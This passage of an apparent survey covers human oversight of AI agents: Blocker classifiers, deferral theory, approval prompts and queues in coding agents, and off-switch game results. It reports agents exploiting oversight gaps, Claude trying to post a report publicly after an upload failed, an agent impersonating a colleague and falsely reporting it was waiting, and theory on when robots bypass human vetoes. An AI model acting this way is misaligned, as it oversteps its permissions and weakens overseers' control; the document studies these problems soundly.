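Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much labour the human phase requires. If a reviewer spends t seconds on each observation, the total time is t multiplied by the number of observations. The Blocker, however, needs a certain number of *catastrophic* examples, N, and most of what the reviewer sees is harmless. If only one observation in ρ is an attempted catastrophe, the reviewer has to get through ρ × N observations to collect N of them. The total time is therefore:

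C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the reviewer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such attempts. The reviewer therefore needed 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low only because a new agent often enters the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, perhaps one trained on a similar game, the reviewer would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds to teach the Blocker this one rule. That is about 110 days of continuous work, or more than 330 eight-hour days.

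Paradoxically, the safer the agent, the more human time it takes to train an automatic reviewer for it. A careful agent gives the person almost nothing to veto, so the Blocker has few examples to learn from, but the agent's rare catastrophes may be just as bad as a careless agent's. An agent that learns quickly can make the problem worse, because it may stop making mistakes before the reviewer has recorded enough of them. The same problem arises when an engineer supervises a good coding agent, since months of reviews may produce only a handful of justified vetoes.

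Vetoes can also prevent the agent from producing examples the reviewer needs. The Space Invaders agent starts each game at the left of the screen. When the reviewer blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 70 hours of labelling to see enough shots at all three. They solved the problem by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a video game but not always possible with a car or a hospital patient.

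Some catastrophes are also hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, the agent can die by walking off a ledge. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching those frames would take a year or more. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to games like this, let alone to richer environments.

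Their proposed remedies mostly reduce one of the terms in the formula. An agent that seeks out catastrophes early in training, while the reviewer is there to block them, would lower ρ. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would lower N. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried an agent that learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans ahead. In a small grid world where the catastrophe is falling into water, a Blocker trained on 500 of this agent's steps agreed with the human decisions 78% of the time, compared with 57% when trained on an ordinary agent's steps. With 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 86%. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the planning agent's behaviour gave the Blocker a better mix of examples.

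The rest of their results give reason for caution about such figures. After 1,000 steps, the planning agent's Blocker caught every catastrophic action in a test on held-out examples, but the agent still fell into the water 22 times during training. The ordinary agent, with its own Blocker, fell in 157 times. Presumably the planning agent reached situations the test examples did not cover.

### When the agent outgrows the Blocker

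Saunders and colleagues saw a more serious failure of this kind in their first attempt at Road Runner. A flaw in the game's scoring lets an agent earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the harder second level. The reward therefore favoured the deaths that the Blocker was supposed to prevent.

Deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had reached a situation that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and there the Blocker let fatal actions through. This could happen without the agent having any information about the Blocker. The agent chose actions partly at random, the Blocker stopped most of the fatal ones, and training reinforced whatever got through and scored well. This is overoptimisation again, with a classifier's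 errors in place of a reward model's. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that whether a learner adapts to being overridden also depends on its learning algorithm.

To repair the Blocker, the researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train it, then retrained it. Deaths fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so a few labeling errors had evidently caused most of them. The fiftyfold improvement reported for Road Runner comes from this corrected Blocker.

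It is less reassuring that nobody could have seen the problem when the person handed over to the Blocker. The Blocker seemed to work for millions of frames, and the researchers discovered its weakness only because the agent had exploited it. They could count the deaths and try again because this was an Atari game.

Researchers who train physical robots still hand interventions to a learned model. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a model that detects when a robot's practice is stalling and corrects it, drawing on past interventions. The robots succeeded more often and needed substantially fewer human interventions. The paper also suggests that the main problem in this kind of training is slow, unproductive practice rather than catastrophic failure, which may explain why an imperfect model is so useful there. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to step in, what to do and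 when to hand back control, but a person can still take over as a safety backstop, which the Road Runner results suggest is wise.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Another remedy from Saunders and colleagues was to let the human reviewer take breaks. The reviewer could leave while the agent stayed in situations that the Blocker handled reliably, and return when the agent was about to enter a new one. However, they required that whatever decides when to call the reviewer back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

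In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when a learner can provably come close to this. Their agent faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Asking a person instead of acting on one's own judgement is called **deferral**. The mentor is an oracle here because the agent decides when to involve them.

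Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving the whole series is the product of these probabilities. Even an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a good average is not enough. Plaut and colleagues instead require the *total* gap between the agent's chance of survival and the mentor's to shrink towards zero as the number of steps, T, grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to shrink towards zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

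Their first theorem shows that this is impossible in general. Suppose that all situations lie along a line with 10,000 sections, and that knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. (These numbers are invented, but the proof uses the same construction.) An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. About half of its guesses will be wrong, so it will take about 450,000 wrong actions. If each carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas a mentor who knew the safe action in every section would face no risk.

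The guarantee is possible if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough that an agent could learn it in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers. At each step, it uses these policies to pick an action, then looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts alone, except that it occasionally asks at random to help it learn.

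The proof combines two facts. Learning from the mentor makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations makes each remaining mistake cheap. The second fact depends on an assumption called **local generalisation**. If x is the current situation and x′ is a past one, then:

|safety in x of the right action for x − safety in x of the right action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

"Right" here means whatever the mentor would do, and L is a constant. In other words, copying the mentor's answer from a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again.

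### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantee is only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system. In their model, the mentor also follows a fixed policy and answers before the situation changes, so the model doesn't account for real people getting tired or taking time to reply.

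Local generalisation can also fail. For a coding agent, two deletion commands may differ by a single character, yet one removes old files while the other removes a customer database. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a better description of the situations would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. That seems right, but it makes similarity difficult to measure, and the algorithm requires those measurements to be perfect. Plaut and colleagues accept that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

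Experiments suggest that the problem of deciding when to ask an expert for help is far from solved. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, across 19 environments that included puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. Some methods asked when the agent's confidence was low and others when its surroundings looked unfamiliar. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random, with a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. A policy trained directly under the test conditions did substantially better in ten environments, which shows that better rules for asking exist.

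Those experiments used simulated experts and scored methods on average reward minus a penalty for asking for help. Asking at random can score well on that measure, but it would be a poor defence against a rare catastrophe. An agent that asks on a tenth of its steps would, on average, face nine out of ten dangerous moments without help.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the original guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments where some mistakes are irreversible. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it still asks less and less often, but this can happen very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the theorem allows the share of steps on which the agent asks to shrink as slowly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. At that rate, with n = 10 and ignoring constants, the share would fall to 1% only after 10^44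 steps. This is a worst-case bound for an agent that begins with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that some initial data would improve it considerably. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

A mentor may not be available, especially if AI systems far outnumber the people supervising them. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no one to ask but can always choose to do nothing. Doing nothing is safe, but it earns no reward, and the agent never finds out what would have happened if it had acted. Their algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones that a mistake would be tolerable, and it stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. They prove that some such caution is necessary, since an agent that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can face an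 infinite expected loss. They also prove that when every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent can't safely find out whether acting would help, so the best it can do is to do nothing every time.

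## Approval prompts in working agents, and the delay they cause

Most working agents have someone to ask, usually the person who gave them the task. Their questions are mostly mundane, such as whether they may run a program or edit a file, and a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds a day. The agent waits while the developer notices, understands and answers each one.

### One command, from proposal to result

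An agent acts by making **tool calls**, in which the model names an operation, such as running a command or editing a file, and fills in the details. The model depends on the **harness**, the software around it, to enforce its permissions, run its tools and return the results. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists approval gates as one of six dimensions of harness design. Another is sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off part of the computer.

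Suppose the coding agent wants to delete a directory of old files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with approval prompts switched on, the command goes through roughly these steps:

1. The harness checks the command against the user's permission rules. An **allow rule** lets matching commands run without a prompt.
2. If no rule covers the command, the harness pauses the agent and shows the command to the user.
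3. The user approves the command, refuses it, or approves it and chooses "don't ask again", which lets similar commands through in future.
4. After an approval, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model. After a refusal, the model has to find another way forward or ask the user what to do.

Turan (2026) notes in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that agent frameworks such as LangGraph include a ready-made pause for human approval, but that developers usually decide by intuition which actions should trigger it.

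The engineer in this example sees a line of text naming a directory, but not the facts that determine whether the deletion is safe, such as whether another program still reads those files. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that approval prompts can be too frequent or too technical, and can come after the decision that matters. For instance, by the time an agent asks to delete the old files, it may already have rewritten the program to work without them.

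Even after a refusal, the agent still has a task to finish. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. An agent might respond to a refusal as Claude did to the failed upload, so a reviewer who rejects one action has to be ready to judge the next, which may be worse.

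### How products decide when to ask

Claude Code now prompts users for approval much less often. "Auto mode" has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier checks tool calls in the user's place. If it blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Users can also turn the prompts off altogether with "bypass permissions" mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on.

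Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers a similar range of permission modes. In Anthropic's comparison of the two products, Codex's Auto-review mode corresponds to auto mode, and its Full Access mode to bypassing permissions. Zhu and Cai, drawing on OpenAI's product records, report that Codex can also work on a task in an isolated cloud environment and return the finished changes for review. The user then approves the result instead of each step.

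In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, the user and the agent write the plan together, the agent asks for approval before certain actions, and the user can check the final answer. Zhu and Cai point out that the system's tests do not show whether supervision with so many approvals stays effective over long periods or under heavy workloads.

Some developers have also standardised how AI systems request input from users. Under the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools, a tool can request information from the user during a task, and the user can accept, reject or cancel the request. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which passes work between agents, has an "input-required" state in which a task can wait until somebody answers, then continue where it left off. This saves the work done so far but does not shorten the wait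 for an answer.

### What each kind of gate can catch

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a run from a simulated software company to show how several odd but unremarkable steps can add up to a failure. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

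A reviewer who had to approve every action could have stopped the renaming, because it was plainly outside the task. **Per-action approval** catches harm that is visible in a single step, before the step takes effect, but it is much weaker against harm that comes from a combination of steps. For example, an agent with permission to read customer records and send email could leak the records through requests that may each look normal. Per-action approval also misses errors that involve no action, such as a fact the model has made up.

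**Plan approval** asks for one decision before the work begins. It helps when the plan is wrong. It would not have helped with Alex Turner, because a plan to ask Alex, copy the code and start the server is sensible. Many failures do start early, though. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the full logs of 95 failed runs, mostly on question-answering tasks, and trace each failure back to the first error that caused it. In the runs where they could measure it, that error typically came 18% of the way through. The model placed 24 of the 95 errors at the stage where an agent chooses or revises a plan, 13 at the point where the agents received the task, and 34 at the stage where an agent carries out a step, after the user would have approved the plan.

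Users seem to examine plans more closely than commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must be because a plan contains more to disagree with, and because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes.

**Review after the fact** lets the agent finish without waiting. The reviewer sees all the steps together, which gives them the best chance to notice a harmful combination. In software, the agent often submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes for a colleague to check. This review is still a gate, because the changes don't affect the main code until someone accepts them. Automated tests help, but Zhu and Cai caution that they cover only part of what a program should do, and that tests written by the agent may share its mistakes.

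Once an action has taken effect, later review can only limit the damage. For example, restoring files from a backup does not recall a sent email. Restoring an earlier state may not help even when nothing has left the computer. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. Nearly all of these runs left outside systems untouched, so the reversible share may be lower in real use.

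Wang and colleagues also estimated that some kind of human review would have caught the error in 33% of the runs, compared with 74% for an independent judge that read the evidence the agent had ignored. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. A person who sees only the next command won't see that evidence. The 33% and 74% estimates rest on a language model's judgements about what would have worked, which Wang and colleagues have not yet checked against human annotators or tested by rerunning the tasks.

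**Escalation on a risk signal** means the harness scores each action and asks a person only about those that score above a threshold. This avoids many prompts if the scores are accurate. It misses harmful actions that look routine, and a threshold low enough to catch those will also stop many harmless actions. Turan tested this on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. Simple rules settled some of the actions, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous action also triggered a prompt for practically every safe one.

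Asking for approval of every action to make up for a weak risk score wears out the reviewer. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. When this reviewer received all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64%. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. With a harness that escalated 88% of routine actions, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. With one that escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

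The simulation's result follows from the assumption that a person's reliability falls with every request, not from measurements of real people. **Approval fatigue**, the decline in attention after many routine requests, is well documented, but the shape of Turan's curve is a guess. Still, the simulation illustrates how an unnecessary prompt can reduce safety as well as speed.

### What a wait costs

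Approvals burden different people in different ways. Suppose an agent asks for approval at 6:05 in the evening, five minutes after the engineer has gone home, and the engineer answers at nine the next morning. The approval takes almost 15 hours to arrive, but the engineer spends perhaps ten seconds on it.

If the engineer had still been at work, the delay would have been short, but the prompt would have interrupted other work. Returning to that work takes time, so ten seconds of reading can use up several minutes. Some opportunities also disappear during the wait. A cheap fare may sell out, or an online shop with a fault may keep losing orders until someone approves the repair.

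Long waits can also make an approval less reliable. The engineer approves the deletion of a directory as it was when the agent asked, but another program may have saved something there since. Wang and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact version the reviewer examined, so that any change since then invalidates it.

Latency rises sharply when a reviewer is nearly fully occupied. The following example is illustrative. One reviewer can handle 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds on average, and many agents send their requests to this person. In the simplest standard model of a queue:

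average delay in hours = 1 / (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average delay | Average number of requests in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 1 |
| 100 | 83% | 3 minutes | 5 |
| 115 | 96% | 12 minutes | 23 |
| 119 | 99% | 1 hour | 119 |
| 120 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

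The delay includes the review itself, and the last column includes the request under review. Increasing requests from 100 to 115 an hour adds 15% more work but quadruples the average delay.

The model assumes that:

- requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate
- review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution)
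- the reviewer takes requests in order and never takes a break
- no agent withdraws a request, however long the wait.

Delays occur even below 120 requests an hour because requests sometimes arrive close together, and the reviewer can't use earlier idle time to handle them. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the average delay at 115 requests an hour would fall from 12 minutes to about 6. If requests came in bursts, for example because the whole team starts its agents at nine o'clock, the delay would be longer.

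The least realistic assumption is that requests keep arriving regardless of the queue. An agent waiting for an answer usually stops sending requests, so with a fixed number of agents the queue can't grow forever, but the agents sit idle. If each task needs 40 approvals, which take 20 minutes of the reviewer's time in total, one reviewer can support three tasks an hour, however many agents are running. If each approval takes 12 minutes to arrive, each task spends eight hours waiting.

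A second reviewer would cut the average delay at 115 requests an hour from 12 minutes to about 40 seconds. Each reviewer would then be idle slightly more than half the time, which a manager may see as waste. Fast approval requires this idle time, which is expensive when the reviewers are engineers.

### How users get around the prompts

Many users respond to these delays by removing the prompts. In figures Anthropic published for Claude Code in August 2026, before auto mode became the default, users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concerned safe commands, which would partly explain the high rate, but Anthropic suspects that many users were approving by reflex. In its own experiment, people stopped only about one in seven plainly dangerous commands.

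As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash, the program that runs the agent's shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule almost as broad, such as one allowing every command that begins with "python". A Python command can delete files or send data over the internet. If both percentages refer to all active users, as seems likely, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost any action. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

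Other users skipped the rules. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for Bash, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because the prompts made its engineers more likely to turn off the checks entirely.

A developer who adds more prompts may therefore end up with less oversight. A per-action gate that looks strict in a product's description may, on half of its users' computers, allow any command that starts with an approved word. Auto mode prevents this by ignoring very broad allow rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

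The benefit of removing prompts is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. The mode may not have caused the whole difference, because those users or their employers chose to adopt it. Developers with well-tested projects, for example, may be more willing to let an agent work alone and may also produce more code anyway. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the extra code.

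If the increase is real, some of the queue moves to pull request review, because somebody usually has to do that review. A reviewer who was busy 80% of the time would have no time to spare after a 25% increase. In the queue example, the same increase takes the load from 96 requests an hour, with an average delay of two and a half minutes, to 120 an hour, at which the queue never reaches a stable length.

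### How much review is still needed

How much human work an agent needs depends on more than how often it is right. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, at the data company Scale AI, compared 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent read a patient's record and answered a question such as whether the patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and a person would review the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

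share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

Chatrath and colleagues chose a threshold for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if they could be 95% confident that the system and human review together were at least 76% reliable. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 392 of every 1,000 hospital audits, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 296.

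The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right about 84% of the time, and GPT-5.4's about 78%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels across all its answers, and the only threshold that met the selection rule was one that sent every case to a person.

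These figures come from stored records rather than live use in a hospital. Chatrath and colleagues also assumed that reviewers get 90% of their cases right, rather than measuring their accuracy. GPT-5.4 would fail to qualify if reviewers' success rate dropped below about 80%, while Sonnet 5 would still qualify at 68%. The assumption also means that no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. At a reliability target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases.

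People also remain central to OpenAI's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. A company that applied the same approval rule to both would probably waste its reviewers' time on the checks and leave them too little time for the code.

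## Wrong vetoes and the decision to ask

Human review can make an agent's results worse, even when it is instant and free, because some refusals will be mistakes. The **veto risk** of sending an action for approval is the expected loss from these wrong vetoes. An agent should ask only when the reviewer is likely to prevent more harm than the veto risk.

### When asking pays

Suppose the coding agent wants to delete a directory. The deletion has a 0.8 probability of being good, which is worth +10 to the company, and a 0.2 probability of destroying something useful, which is worth −20. Leaving the directory alone is worth 0. Deleting it at once is therefore worth 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). A perfect reviewer would block every bad deletion and no good ones, which would raise the average to 8.

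Now suppose the reviewer catches 13.6% of bad actions, the rate at which people stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and blocks 3% of good ones. (Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission requests. Nobody knows how many of those refusals are mistakes, so the figure is only a plausible stand-in.)

| Reviewer | Harm prevented | Veto risk | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
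| Perfect | 4.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Catches 13.6% of bad actions, blocks 3% of good ones | 0.54 | 0.24 | 4.30 |
| Catches 13.6% of bad actions, blocks 10% of good ones | 0.54 | 0.80 | 3.74 |

The third reviewer adds only 0.30, less than a tenth of what a perfect reviewer would add. The fourth makes things worse, even though they refuse bad actions more often than good ones. The break-even point is a wrong-veto rate of 6.8%.

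The general rule comes from subtracting the value of acting at once from the value of asking. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G the gain if it is good and L the loss if it is bad. The reviewer catches a share c of bad actions and blocks a share v of good ones, and the wait costs d. If the action has a positive expected value, the agent should ask when:

(1 − p) × c × L > p × v × G + d

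The left side is the harm prevented, and the right side is the veto risk plus the loss from delay. In the example with 3% wrong vetoes, asking is a mistake if the loss from delay is more than 0.30.

If delay does no harm, a reviewer does more good than harm only if c/v > pG/((1 − p)L). The right side is 2 for the deletion, so the reviewer must refuse bad deletions at more than twice the rate of good ones. It is above 1 for every action with a positive expected value. A reviewer who refuses at random, without reading, has c/v = 1 and so does more harm than good on such actions.

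The same mediocre reviewer can be worth asking about one action and not another. Suppose a routine edit is worth +10 with probability 0.98 and −20 with probability 0.02. On average, review prevents 0.05 of harm but loses 0.29 through wrong vetoes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If the rare bad outcome were −400 instead of −20, review would prevent 1.09 of harm, and the agent should ask.

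When an action has a negative expected value, the alternative to asking is to drop it. If the deletion were equally likely to be good or bad, acting at once would be worth −5 and sending it to the third reviewer about −3.8. Both are worse than doing nothing, so the agent should drop the deletion rather than propose it and hope that a weak reviewer will stop it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied the same choice in a robot that can disable its own off switch. They were responding to an old worry in AI safety that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once off. They proposed that the robot should instead try to maximise the human's utility (a number for how good an outcome is for that person) while being uncertain what that utility is.

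The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can act at once, which bypasses the off switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would allow the action |
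|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The robot's incentive to wait is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of asking, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting or doing nothing. For the directory, Δ is 4 with the perfect reviewer, 0.30 with the third reviewer and −0.26 with the fourth. The asking rule above is therefore the condition that Δ is positive, with a delay cost added.

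The first theorem concerns a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Δ is then never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gets to carry out a good action, and because it wants what the human wants, it also benefits when the human stops a bad one. The human's decision gives the robot information about U, which a random shutdown, such as one caused by a lightning strike, would not.

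The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but its confidence affects the size of the incentive. If the robot is 99.9% sure that the action is worth +10 and assigns a 0.1% chance to its being worth −20, Δ is only 0.02. Almost any loss from asking would cancel that.

### Human error and machine certainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues next considered a robot that believes it knows U exactly, so the human can't tell it anything new. If the human is rational, asking and acting give the same result, and the robot has no reason to ask. If there is any chance the human will decide wrongly, asking is worse. A machine can therefore share a person's goals completely and still bypass that person, because it regards a refusal as a mistake that the person would regret.

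Sometimes the machine would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and a toddler is unlikely to notice a real fault or respond to it sensibly, so an off switch on the back seat would make the journey more dangerous.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) added a penalty for communicating. A robot that is certain about the human's preferences then never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept only their best estimate never asked, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

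Most people are neither perfectly rational nor toddlers. To model them, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the probability of approval rise smoothly with the action's value:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the action competing against doing nothing. Here β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 the human is rational, and as β grows the decisions approach coin flips. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to wait becomes:

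Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is a human decision that goes against the robot's best guess, and π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections are not random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives a much simpler test from the same assumptions. The robot should wait if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). The next table applies this test to an action with an expected value of 4, the same as the deletion's. The first row also uses the deletion's standard deviation.

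| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Largest β at which it should ask | How often that human would block an action worth +10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 36% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.1 | about 1 in 7,000 |

Each time the robot's uncertainty halves, the β it can tolerate falls to a quarter. As the robot learns more about a person's preferences, it therefore soon has no reason to ask anyone who makes mistakes.

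For any β, though, the formula for human error gives reviewers at least a 50% chance of refusing a harmful action, and a higher chance the greater the harm. It therefore can't describe a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. A person who approves by reflex makes a different kind of mistake, and the thresholds in the table overestimate how useful that person would be.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot extremely uncertain kept it deferential but made it less useful. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to do, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

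The game also treats acting without approval and disabling the off switch as a single move. Benavoli and colleagues go further and interpret any failure to defer as disabling the switch. In a real product, however, a coding agent can make a routine edit without asking while its stop button still works, as happens whenever a person is on the loop rather than in it. The results are therefore a better guide to when an agent should request approval than to whether it would resist being stopped.

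### The price of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives orders, where the human in the earlier cases only answered proposals. In each round, the human orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. One robot always obeys. Another uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then picks the action that best fits the estimate.

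If the human always gives the best order, no robot can do better than the obedient one. If the human sometimes errs, the second robot, using the best possible estimate, does better on average. For example, an engineer who has carefully kept every customer record for months and then orders the agent to delete the customer database has probably typed the wrong name. The obedient robot would carry out that order, as it would any other mistake. With enough experience, the second robot obeys only the orders that are optimal.

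The advantage over blind obedience takes time to appear. An erratic human leaves more room for improvement but also gives noisier evidence, so the robot needs longer to learn what that human wants. Blind obedience therefore does the least harm at the start, when the robot knows little about the human.

The advantage also depends on the robot having a good model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues tested this by simulating robots whose models had too many or too few features, meaning properties of an action that might matter to the human. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot too obedient, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. With features missing, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had followed orders. Suppose an engineer keeps certain old files because an auditor needs them, but the agent's model covers only the age and size of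 files. The agent treats the order to keep them as an error and deletes them.

A robot can partly check for this problem. Milli and colleagues had it obey the first ten orders regardless. After each one, it worked out whether preferences inferred from that order alone would have led it to obey. With a complete model, they almost always should. If they often would not have, the robot concluded that its model was missing something and kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

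They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience while their models of people are unreliable. This seems right for coding agents too, although obeying an order to delete something is much riskier than obeying an order to stop.

### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, but an engineer who approves an agent's commands usually knows much less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) showed that this gap in knowledge can make it optimal for an AI to act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational, wants the same thing as the AI and can answer without time or effort.

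Their main example involves deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
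|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

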